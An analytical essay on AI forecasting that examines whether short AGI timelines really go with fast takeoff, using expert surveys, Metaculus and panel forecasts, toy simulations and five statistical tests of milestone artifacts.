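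Only the last two explanations imply that respondents actually expect part of the gap to happen, because robots might lag behind other AI and adoption takes time. There is some evidence against the explanation about physical work. When people named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

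Definitions also get lost when people cite these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reasonably treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues asked about a much harder milestone. An older survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it differently. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 onwards, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a median date of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for a 50% chance. Because the definitions differ, comparing those dates with Grace and colleagues' 2047 would tell us little about whether experts have changed their minds.

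#### The next round of the survey

AI Impacts published the next round of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10% of the people invited responded. The 50% date was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, a gap of 56 years. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* still gives no clear explanation for the gap. It also says the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

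| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Across these three rounds, the date for every task correlates almost perfectly with the gap between it and the date for every occupation. For each year the every-task date moved earlier, the gap shrank by about 2.7 years. This is mostly because the two forecasts shrank in proportion. Between 2022 and 2024, the time until AI could do every task fell from 38 years to 18, and the time until it could do every occupation fell from 142 years to 74. Both roughly halved, so the gap between them did too. Someone who mistook the gap for a takeoff could read the correlation as strong evidence that short timelines go with fast takeoff.

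The direct questions about takeoff don't show the same pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that milestone stayed at 10%, and the chance within 30 years stayed at 60%. The starting milestone was the same in both years, so a change in definition can't have hidden a change in takeoff. I would not rely on this result too heavily, because people tend to give round numbers and a median of 10% could hide a small shift, but it is better evidence about takeoff than the gap between tasks and occupations.

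### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI system and for the "first general AI". Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for the weaker milestone moved nine months later and the median for the stronger one moved eight months earlier.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
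|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.2 years |

If takeoff is the gap between the dates forecast for the two questions, it became 17 months shorter. For people who date AGI by the stronger question, timelines and takeoff shortened together, while for those who date it by the weaker question, timelines lengthened as takeoff shortened. The same numbers support both claims, and two forecasts at two times can't settle which pattern is more typical.

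The later forecast for the weaker milestone may have little to do with the pace of AI. The median was 24 months away in November 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. If forecasters give a milestone the same chance of arriving every month, the median date moves eight months later when eight months pass without it, even if nobody has learned anything else. This can't explain the change for the stronger milestone, whose median went from 7.6 years away to 6.2. Either forecasters became more optimistic about it or different forecasters took part.

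A median forecast can move because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three people forecast 2026, 2028 and 2030, and two newcomers then forecast 2031 and 2032. The median moves from 2028 to 2030. People can also answer one Metaculus question without answering the other, so the gap between the two medians may differ from the gap a typical forecaster expects. To measure how that expected gap changed between two dates, we would need forecasts from people who answered both questions on both dates.

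The questions also limit what can be inferred from the gap. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticizes Metaculus's definition of AGI as both too strict and too weak. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system might do remote jobs or help with science long before it qualifies. It also leaves out carrying out long projects and having new scientific insights, so a system could qualify without being able to do most remote jobs. Part of the 4.2 years could therefore be time spent waiting for better robots. The gap also ends at AGI, so it doesn't cover the transition from AGI to superintelligence that Bostrom calls takeoff.

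Other groups have adapted Metaculus's definition. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, counted AGI as arriving when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to unmask the AI. The AI competes against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts. This version doesn't require a robot, so a forecaster who thinks robotics is the bottleneck should give Samotsvety's milestone an earlier date than Metaculus's.

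People who use the same definition sometimes still disagree. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting political events, used Metaculus's definition in 2022 and gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The Metaculus median is now 2032. Some of the difference is because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared, and some may be because Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

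### A demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and its definition of AGI is among the strictest in any survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
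- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

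The 2050 date is conditional, so it is earlier than the date by which an expert gives AGI an overall chance of 50%. That overall chance corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast and interpolate between 2050 and 2065, the date is about 2057. The question is also about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does. A footnote in the same post sets a harder test, defining AGI by "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile.

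The difference between the panel's 2050 and Metaculus's 2032 therefore doesn't show that the panel expects AI to develop more slowly. For a cleaner comparison, the institute also asked when AI would complete software tasks on METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% reliability. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups were forecasting the same measurement, so they disagree about pace, as Carla does with Ana and Ben. The experts' forecast may well be too late. During the survey, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

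The panel also provides some evidence about Cotra's sceptics. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 9 or higher. They give AGI by 2039 only about a 20% chance (80% of 25%). On these figures, the panel thinks AI is more likely to match agriculture's impact by 2040 than to meet the institute's definition of AGI by then. The comparison mixes averages with medians, and the panel's experts aren't the people Cotra describes. Still, when the definition of AGI is this demanding, there may be no slow transformation after AGI, because much of the transformation comes before it. That suggests the definition could account for a large part of the gap that people report.

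A looser definition gives very different dates. In early October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The respondents were all given the same definition, but they could set very different thresholds for "a wide range" and "well-trained".

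Only 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed. At least 17 of the 103 therefore think that AGI exists but superintelligence doesn't, so for them a takeoff by Bostrom's definition has begun. The poll also found that 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself, a larger share than thought AGI existed. Some researchers therefore place self-improvement before AGI, while others presumably place it after.

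### Correlation between people and within one person

When a survey finds that people with short AGI timelines also expect fast takeoffs, the correlation is across people. It doesn't show how timelines and takeoff speed are correlated within one person's beliefs. For example, if Ana learned that AGI would arrive unusually early, she might or might not expect a shorter takeoff than she does now, depending on what she thinks would make AGI arrive early.

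The two correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose Ana and Ben now both give even odds to capability rising by 1 or 2 orders of magnitude a year. Ana still puts AGI at 4 orders of magnitude, and Ben still puts it at 8.

| Forecaster | If growth is 2 a year | If growth is 1 a year | Average AGI date | Average takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | AGI in 2 years, takeoff 3 years | AGI in 4 years, takeoff 6 years | 3 years | 4.5 years |
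| Ben | AGI in 4 years, takeoff 1 year | AGI in 8 years, takeoff 2 years | 6 years | 1.5 years |

Ana and Ben each think that later AGI would mean a slower takeoff, because slow growth causes both. But Ben's average date for AGI is later than Ana's, and his average takeoff is shorter. A survey that collected only their averages would find that short timelines go with slow takeoff, which neither of them believes. Pooling all four scenarios gives a correlation of −0.25, which doesn't describe the relationship either of them expects or the difference between their forecasts.

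AGI dates and takeoff lengths can also be correlated across forecasters when no individual forecaster believes they are correlated. Suppose capability is now at 0, and Dev is certain it will rise by 2 a year while Elena is certain it will rise by 1. Both put AGI at 4 and superintelligence at 10. Each thinks a government might halt progress for four years, after which it would resume at the same rate. Dev expects AGI in two years, or six with the delay, and a three-year takeoff either way. Elena expects AGI in four years, or eight with the delay, and a six-year takeoff either way. Neither would change their takeoff estimate on learning that AGI had come early, but with or without the delay, Elena expects a later AGI and a longer takeoff than Dev does.

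Someone planning for the future should use the correlation within their own beliefs to decide which combinations of date and pace to prepare for. The correlation between people is useful for predicting a person's views on takeoff from their timelines. In a footnote, Cotra makes a claim about this second correlation, that people who expect slower takeoff probably also expect fully automated science to come later. This is compatible with her suspicion that many people expect both early AGI and a slow transformation, because the footnote compares people's dates for the same milestone.

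Changes in one person's forecasts over time come closer to measuring the correlation within their beliefs, provided they keep the same definitions and report both timelines and takeoff speed each time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a LessWrong post, tracks individual forecasters because a change in an aggregate might only reflect a change in who is forecasting. It found that only one of the people it followed, Benjamin Todd, moved his AGI date earlier during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters were probably reacting to the same news, so ten of them moving together would be much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts.

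The anonymized responses to the 2023 AI Impacts survey are public and would allow a better test of the correlation across people. About 280 respondents estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence. Among those who also gave a date for high-level machine intelligence, anyone could check whether people with earlier dates gave higher chances. All respondents saw the same wording, although they may have interpreted it differently.

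The survey's question format could produce a false correlation when takeoff speed is measured as the gap between two of its dates. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Each person kept the same format throughout. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, and the second format has produced later dates in earlier surveys too. If it also doubled the time to a later milestone, from 25 years to 50, the gap between the two milestones would double from 8 years to 16. People with longer timelines would then report longer gaps because of the format they happened to receive. Calculating the correlation separately for each format would avoid this problem.

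## Testing whether a correlation is real

Survey formats, milestone definitions and forecast horizons can all make short AI timelines appear to go with a short takeoff, or with a long one. Events in the world can also link the two. A real coupling exists when something affects both the date AI reaches a milestone and the speed of its climb afterwards. There are at least three candidates:

- **A shared rate of progress.** If companies keep adding computing power quickly, AI reaches the start milestone sooner and climbs faster after it.
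- **Automation before and after the milestone.** If AI is very useful to AI researchers, it brings the start milestone forward and then shortens the rest of the climb.
- **Compute that accumulates while people wait.** If the start milestone comes late for some reason other than a lack of chips, companies will have more hardware with which to run and improve the first AI that reaches it.

The first two make short timelines go with fast takeoff, and the third does the opposite.

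The shared rate may depend on the date. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), which is about *AI 2027*, Lifland says he expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s. A takeoff that started in 2036 would then have slower-growing inputs than one that started in 2028, even if both began with identical AI.

### Four simulated futures

Five tests help separate real couplings from artifacts, and a model small enough to check by hand shows how they work. The model counts how many times AI has doubled the speed of AI research. It has two uncertain inputs: the length of the first doubling, which is 1 or 2 years, and the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, which is 0.5 or 1. The four combinations are equally likely. The last four columns show how many years from now AI reaches each level.

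| Run | First doubling | Ratio | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings | 4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 years | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2 years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

A ratio of 0.5 is extreme, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Choosing a start and an end milestone means choosing two of the last four columns. If takeoff runs from 2 doublings to 4, it lasts 0.375, 2, 0.75 and 4 years in the four runs. The correlation between its start date and its duration is 0.76, so earlier takeoffs tend to be shorter.

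### Test 1: change the inputs and keep the thresholds

Keep the milestones at 2 and 4 doublings and change one input at a time, starting from run 1.

| Change to run 1 | Start date | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| First doubling takes 2 years | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ratio is 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each change makes takeoff both later and longer, so each input really does link timing and duration within the model. If no input affected both, the correlation would have to come from something else, such as varying thresholds, a selected sample, or inputs that the modeller sampled as correlated. Some inputs can also create a positive correlation while others create a negative one, and the overall sign then depends on how uncertain the modeller is about each.

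Anyone can try this test on Davidson's model, because Epoch AI hosts a playground for changing the model's inputs one at a time. Epoch AI also provides a parameter importance analysis, which it calls superficial. The main difficulty is that an input may look like a fact about the world but also move a milestone, as Davidson's effective FLOP gap does.

### Test 2: change the thresholds and keep the world

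In a single future, run 3, the start date and takeoff length change when only the start milestone moves. With the end fixed at 4 doublings, moving the start from 1 doubling to 2 and then 3 changes the start date from 2 years from now to 3 and then 3.5. The takeoff shrinks from 1.75 years to 0.75 and then 0.25.

This test measures how large an artifact different milestone definitions could create. Moving the start from 2 doublings to 3 shortens run 3's takeoff by two thirds, while making all of run 3 happen twice as fast, which turns it into run 1, shortens it by only half. If two forecasters could plausibly place the start one doubling apart, the difference between their takeoff lengths is weak evidence about whether they expect progress at different speeds. But this kind of artifact can't contribute to the correlation across runs in a simulation that uses the same thresholds in every run.

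Some models draw a threshold at random or let a user move it indirectly, which can have surprising results. In a public discussion of the AI Futures Model, a reader noticed that a small change to the trend in coding time horizons lengthened the time from the Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers then delayed AC in two ways. Making each doubling of the horizon harder moved AC to January 2040 and superintelligence to March 2044. Slowing the present rate of doubling moved them to December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases.

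Both changes raised the start threshold. In run 3, a higher threshold shortens takeoff, but here takeoff got longer. The model moves the later milestones along with AC, and the developer guessed that slower compute growth by 2040 caused most of the extra time. Uncertainty about what AC requires, combined with an assumption about computing power in the 2030s, can therefore make a late start and a slow takeoff go together in this model. If the assumption is true, the coupling is real, but someone who reports only the correlation will probably attribute it to something else.

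### Test 3: compare both correlations with their expected values

Report the correlation of takeoff duration with the start date and with the end date. By the covariance identity, the two can't both be zero unless every takeoff is equally long, so zero is the wrong standard for at least one of them. Writing σ for a standard deviation, the values to expect are:

- If duration is independent of the start date, its correlation with the end date is σ_D / √(σ_A² + σ_D²).
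- If duration is independent of the end date, its correlation with the start date is −σ_D / √(σ_B² + σ_D²).

In the four runs, the standard deviations are 0.96 years for the start date, 2.23 for the end date and 1.42 for the duration.

| Correlation of duration with | Expected from independence of the other date | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Start date | −0.54 | 0.76 |

A model with no link between start date and duration would still give a correlation of 0.83 between start and end dates, so the observed 0.96 is weaker evidence of a link than it looks. The 0.76 correlation between start date and duration is better evidence, because calculating duration by subtracting the start date from the end date pushes that correlation down.

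As long as later starts tend to go with later ends, there are three possible results. If both correlations are above their expected values, as here, early dates go with short takeoffs whichever date counts as the timeline. If both are below, early dates go with long takeoffs. If the correlation with the start date is above its expected value and the correlation with the end date is below, the direction of the relationship depends on which date counts as the timeline, so a forecaster who reports only one correlation leaves out half the result.

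The comparison needs the dates from each run. Published medians wouldn't be enough. Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI, for example, are about three years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years because, as he explains on AXRP, both distributions have long tails. The runs should also continue past 2100 if possible, because ending them at a fixed year lowers both correlations.

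### Test 4: replace the duration with a rate

Measuring a duration requires two milestones, but a rate can often be calculated without an end milestone. The ratio of successive doubling times is a good measure because it shows whether progress is speeding up. In the four runs, this ratio is an input, so redefining superintelligence doesn't change it.

Its correlation with the start date still depends on where takeoff starts:

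| Takeoff starts at | Correlation between start date and ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 0.00 |
| 2 doublings | 0.39 |
| 3 doublings | 0.61 |

The ratio has no effect on the first doubling, so it can't affect the date of a milestone placed there. By the third doubling, the runs with a ratio of 0.5 have sped up twice, so they reach a milestone there earlier. The link between an early date and a fast takeoff is real, but it is stronger when the start milestone is later, because more automation happens before it.

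The ratio also misses one kind of real coupling. Runs 1 and 3 have the same ratio, although everything in run 3 takes twice as long. A forecaster who finds no correlation between the date and the ratio has found no evidence that early dates go with more acceleration, but early dates might still go with faster progress. Correlating the date with the length of the next doubling after the start milestone would test for this.

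Davidson's model also gives doubling times at set times before full automation, which is another way to measure a rate. Ten years before full automation, AI software has a median doubling time of 2.9 years. This falls to 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before and 0.2 years at one year before. Over the same period, the doubling time of world output falls from 21 years to 0.7 years. These measures avoid the objection that 20% automation is an arbitrary starting point. They still depend on the end milestone, though, so moving full automation earlier would give slower growth one year before it.

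### Test 5: try every reasonable pair of milestones

The last test repeats the correlations for every pair of milestones that a careful forecaster might choose. The four runs allow six pairs:

| Start | End | Start date and duration | End date and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 1 doubling | 3 doublings | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 1 doubling | 4 doublings | 0.50 | 0.98 |
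| 2 doublings | 3 doublings | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 2 doublings | 4 doublings | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 3 doublings | 4 doublings | 0.88 | 0.95 |

All twelve correlations are positive, so it is safe to claim that short timelines go with short takeoffs in this model. The correlation with the start date ranges from 0.50 to 0.88, which is too wide a range to quote a single size.

Choosing reasonable milestones takes some judgment. Including absurd ones can make any result look fragile, but if a forecaster tries only two neighbouring milestones, almost any result will hold up. Published disagreements over which milestones to use are a fair guide. In the AI Futures Model, the starting points would include at least AC and the Superhuman AI Researcher, since people already measure takeoff from both.

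### The AI Futures Project's result

The AI Futures Project's evidence that short timelines go with fast takeoff is based on b, the ratio of successive doubling times for AI's speed-up of AI research. In the December 2025 model, b was below the earlier model's value of 0.7 in 17% of all runs and in 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027.

By Bayes' rule, these shares imply that a run with b below 0.7 is about 2.6 times as likely to reach a superhuman coder in 2027 as a run with a higher b. Even so, 65% of the runs that get there in 2027 have a slower takeoff than the old model's by this measure. If the date and b were both normally distributed after rescaling, and the 2027 runs were the earliest 5% to 20%, their correlation would be roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

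The group calculates b from the model's inputs:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and m is the number of times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, give a b of about 1.2. When m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, so b falls below 1 and progress accelerates.

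The end milestone isn't in this formula, so moving it can't create the difference between 17% and 35%. The horizon inputs that lengthened takeoff in the developer's experiment aren't in the formula either. A cutoff at a final year shouldn't matter, because the group selected runs by when takeoff started, and every run has a value of b whether or not it reaches superintelligence.

The start milestone could still affect the size of the difference. More automation happens before a superhuman coder than before AC, which is less demanding, and in the four-run example this extra automation made the correlation with the ratio stronger. The same comparison for runs that reach AC in 2027 might therefore show a somewhat smaller difference.

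A low b also doesn't guarantee a short takeoff, because the formula covers only improvements in research taste. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training runs that turn software improvements into a better AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model. A minimum training time should lengthen the shortest takeoffs most, so the correlation between date and duration could have weakened even if the correlation between date and b hasn't changed.

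### What the two stated causes support

The group attributes the correlation partly to shared inputs and partly to correlations it specified itself. These two causes don't support the claim equally well.

#### Inputs that act before and after the milestone

Within the model, an input that affects both timelines and takeoff speed creates a real link between them, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find is probably one such input. A higher rate raises b and reduces how much early automation helps. The group's earlier model didn't properly allow for these diminishing returns. When the group fixed that and also lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before a superhuman coder, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved about two years later.

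Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR supports this explanation, because Kwa draws his inputs independently, except for two that a later conversion links. METR found that stronger diminishing returns to software research and slower automation (a higher 1/v) delay 99% automation of AI research the most.

In Kwa's formula, 1/v also affects what happens later. The table assumes that AI had automated a third of AI research in January 2026, which is within his estimated range, and that effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

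| 1/v | Years to 90% automation | Years from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

If 1/v were the only uncertain input, the date of 90% automation and the time from there to 99% would correlate perfectly, even though nobody had specified a correlation between them.

But Kwa's model produces this result because it uses a single S-shaped curve, with one steepness, for the whole rise in automation, so evidence that the first half of the work is being automated quickly also counts as evidence that the last tenth will be. If the last tasks are hard for some unrelated reason, such as a shortage of data or the need for physical experiments, the early part of the curve is weak evidence about the end. The AI Futures Model makes a similar assumption by applying the same rate of diminishing returns before and after full automation.

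#### Correlations between inputs

The specified correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste is an assumption, so the output can't be evidence for it. Suppose takeoff in the four runs starts at 1 doubling, where the ratio and the date are unrelated. If the modeller then gives a ratio of 0.5 to 75% of the runs with a short first doubling and 25% of the others, the correlation becomes 0.5, which is exactly what the modeller put in.

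The assumption may well be right, since training that makes AI better at coding probably also makes it better at judging experiments. Halstead reasons this way when he treats good results on research taste as a sign that AC is closer. But the argument for the assumption has to come from studies of AI systems.

Rerunning the model with the specified correlations set to zero would show how much each cause contributes, which the two percentages alone don't show. If the share among 2027 runs fell from 35% to about 17%, the published correlation would come only from the assumption. If it stayed near 35%, the shared inputs would produce nearly all of the correlation, and the claim would depend on the model's equations.

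### Kokotajlo's doubt

Kokotajlo doubts the correlation in his own model because part of him expects the hardware that accumulates over a long timeline to make takeoff extremely fast. When the AI Futures Project published the model, he gave a second reason, which is that the first methods to reach the milestones after a long timeline will use computing power inefficiently.

Suppose, for example, that AC needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. In a world where AC arrives early, companies reach it with 10 times today's hardware and 1,000 times today's software efficiency. In a world where AC arrives late because software progress is disappointing, they reach it with 1,000 times today's hardware and only 10 times today's software efficiency. The late world then has 100 times as much hardware for running AI researchers and their experiments as the early world had at AC. It also hasn't yet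 made a 100-fold software improvement that the early world had already made. If automated researchers find that improvement quickly, the late world's takeoff will be much faster.

The argument depends on why the timeline is long. In this example, it is long because software progress was slow. If AC had needed more effective compute than people expected, while hardware and software both kept growing, the late world would still have more hardware, but it would have used up more of the easy software improvements. If AC came late because companies stopped buying chips, hardware wouldn't have accumulated.

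It also matters whether takeoff speed depends more on how much computing power there is or on how quickly it is growing. A large stock helps if automated researchers can turn it into discoveries straight away, but growth matters more if each discovery needs a bigger experiment than the last. In the developer's experiment, slowing growth apparently had the larger effect, since a takeoff that began around 2040 took over four years. This result would not persuade someone who thinks the model undervalues a large stock of hardware.

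Other writers disagree about the direction of the correlation. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* says that if timelines are long, takeoff after the automation of AI research will probably be slower than with short or medium timelines. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. It gives regulation as one way that waiting could lead to a faster takeoff, since a moratorium on large training runs would leave companies with more unused computing power. Chips would keep accumulating under such a moratorium, unlike under a pause that halted all progress.

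The four runs can represent Kokotajlo's argument if we change only their probabilities. Suppose the first doubling is still equally likely to take 1 or 2 years, but a slow start now gives a 90% chance of the accelerating ratio, 0.5, and a fast start gives only a 10% chance. With the end at 4 doublings, the correlations are:

| Takeoff starts at | Start date and duration | End date and duration | Start date and ratio |
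|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | −0.29 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| 2 doublings | −0.07 | 0.80 | −0.52 |
| 3 doublings | 0.39 | 0.75 | −0.02 |

The sign of the correlation now depends on which date is used to measure timelines. If takeoff starts at 1 doubling, short timelines go with slow takeoff when measured by the start date, but with fast takeoff when measured by the end date, in the same runs. Two real causes operate in this model. A slow first doubling makes everything later and longer, while the extra acceleration that comes with it makes the later doublings shorter. Moving the start milestone changes how much each cause affects the start date.

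A failed fifth test doesn't prove that a correlation is only an artifact, because real causes with opposite effects can also make the test fail. Changing each cause separately, as in the first test, can distinguish the two explanations. Kokotajlo's argument could also be partly right without reversing the correlation. If the chance of acceleration is 75% after a slow start and 25% after a fast one, and takeoff runs from 2 doublings to 4, the correlation between start date and duration is still 0.43.

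### What the tests can't settle

A correlation that passes all five tests comes from a factor in the model that affects both the date and the pace. The tests don't show whether that factor exists in the real world. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and he thinks disagreement about how to model takeoff currently matters more than evidence about the value of any input.

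The inputs are uncertain as well. The rate at which AI's research taste improves is central to b, and Lifland says on AXRP that it had essentially not been studied, at least in public. The developers have since begun to use preliminary results on it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the same feedback using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Under the simple relationship b = 2^(1/r − 1), the median gives a b of about 0.89, and the range gives values from 2.8 down to 0.6. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up, whereas 38% of the AI Futures Project's runs have a b below 1. The conversion is rough because the two methods measure research effort differently, but their results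 differ on whether progress speeds up or slows down in the typical case.

There will also be only one takeoff, so nobody will be able to calculate the correlation by comparing many histories, some with early AGI and some with late. But researchers can check the causes one at a time. For instance, they could measure coding ability and research taste in each new AI system and see whether systems that improve unusually quickly at one also improve unusually quickly at the other. If they don't, the correlation that the AI Futures Project specified between those inputs is too strong, and the 35% should be lower.

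## Choosing milestones for a new forecast

The five tests are for finding artifacts in an existing forecast. A forecaster can prevent many of these artifacts in a new forecast by choosing its milestones carefully.

### A ladder of dates

If a forecaster publishes only a takeoff duration, readers can't tell which two milestones it spans or convert it to the milestones they prefer. Publishing dates for a series of milestones lets readers calculate the time between any two of them.

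Cotra's six milestones are a good ladder to start from. In her post for Planned Obsolescence, she defines three levels of automation by imagining that everyone who works in some sector leaves:

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which output would fall by less than 100%. Machines could carry on alone, however badly.
- **Parity** is the first point at which losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing all the people.
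- **Supremacy** is the first point at which output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

She applies each level to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power plants that run them. Most sectors are far from the first level. Farming, for example, isn't adequate in her sense because machines would produce nothing without farmers, even though farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without machines.

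Within one sector, the definitions guarantee the order of the milestones. Losing the AI can't cut output by more than 100%, so parity is possible only if losing the people would cut it by less than 100%, which is adequacy. At supremacy, losing the people wouldn't reduce output, so any sector that still needs its AI has already passed parity.

When she wrote the post, Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years, research parity a couple of years later and research supremacy within another year. She expected production to follow mainly as companies built enough robots for the AI to operate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid 2032 for production parity. She may well have changed them since. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should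 they be?* quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That is weaker than a forecast, but hard to reconcile with research parity in 2030.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post, gives medians of early 2031 and late 2034 for his two milestones. His dates are later than Cotra's and the gap between them is longer, about 3.7 years against 2.4, which fits the claim that short timelines go with fast takeoff. But his second milestone is stricter than hers because it also requires AI to matter more than people in winning wars, which may account for some of the extra time. Readers could not have noticed this difference if the two had published only durations.

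Shared milestones also make it clear when people disagree about more than definitions. Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project both forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, but Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project thinks it probable.

Intermediate milestones also let other people check a forecast before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, which it puts at about 6% likely, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted what would happen on the way.

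With a ladder, subtracting the medians of two rungs usually overstates the time between them, as it does with Davidson's results. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years. (The second figure assumes that research parity arrives before 2035, which accounts for some of the difference.) A forecaster should therefore publish the durations as well as the dates.

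Milestones from different sectors can also arrive in either order. Asked in the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* why his dates for TED-AI and for parity in industry and war were so close, Greenblatt replied that the order depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves quickly, TED-AI probably arrives before there are enough robots, but if it improves slowly, robots and factories may come first. The interval from TED-AI to industrial parity would then be negative in some futures, so research and production need separate sequences of milestones.

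The exact cutoff for a milestone may matter less than the choice of milestone. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that research parity arrives by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for a much stricter milestone, where losing all the people would slow research by only about 5%.

### Thresholds where a feedback loop starts

A reasonable objection is that some thresholds aren't arbitrary. While people still do a small part of AI research, the number of people limits how fast the rest can go. Once AI does all of it, more hardware or better software means more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. A forecaster who defines takeoff as starting at full automation can therefore point to a real change at that threshold.

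Full automation of AI research is a justified threshold if the pace of progress changes sharply at that point and forecasters can tell where the point is. There is some evidence against a sharp change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. If that is right, AI was already speeding up AI development well before full automation.

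The evidence is incomplete because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". People who believe in the loop also disagree about which stage of it is important. Cotra expects the massive acceleration to begin before full automation, at research parity, when AI adds the equivalent of millions of researchers to today's thousands.

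If the pace rises gradually, the start of the loop is a cutoff like any other, and the ordinary artifact remains.

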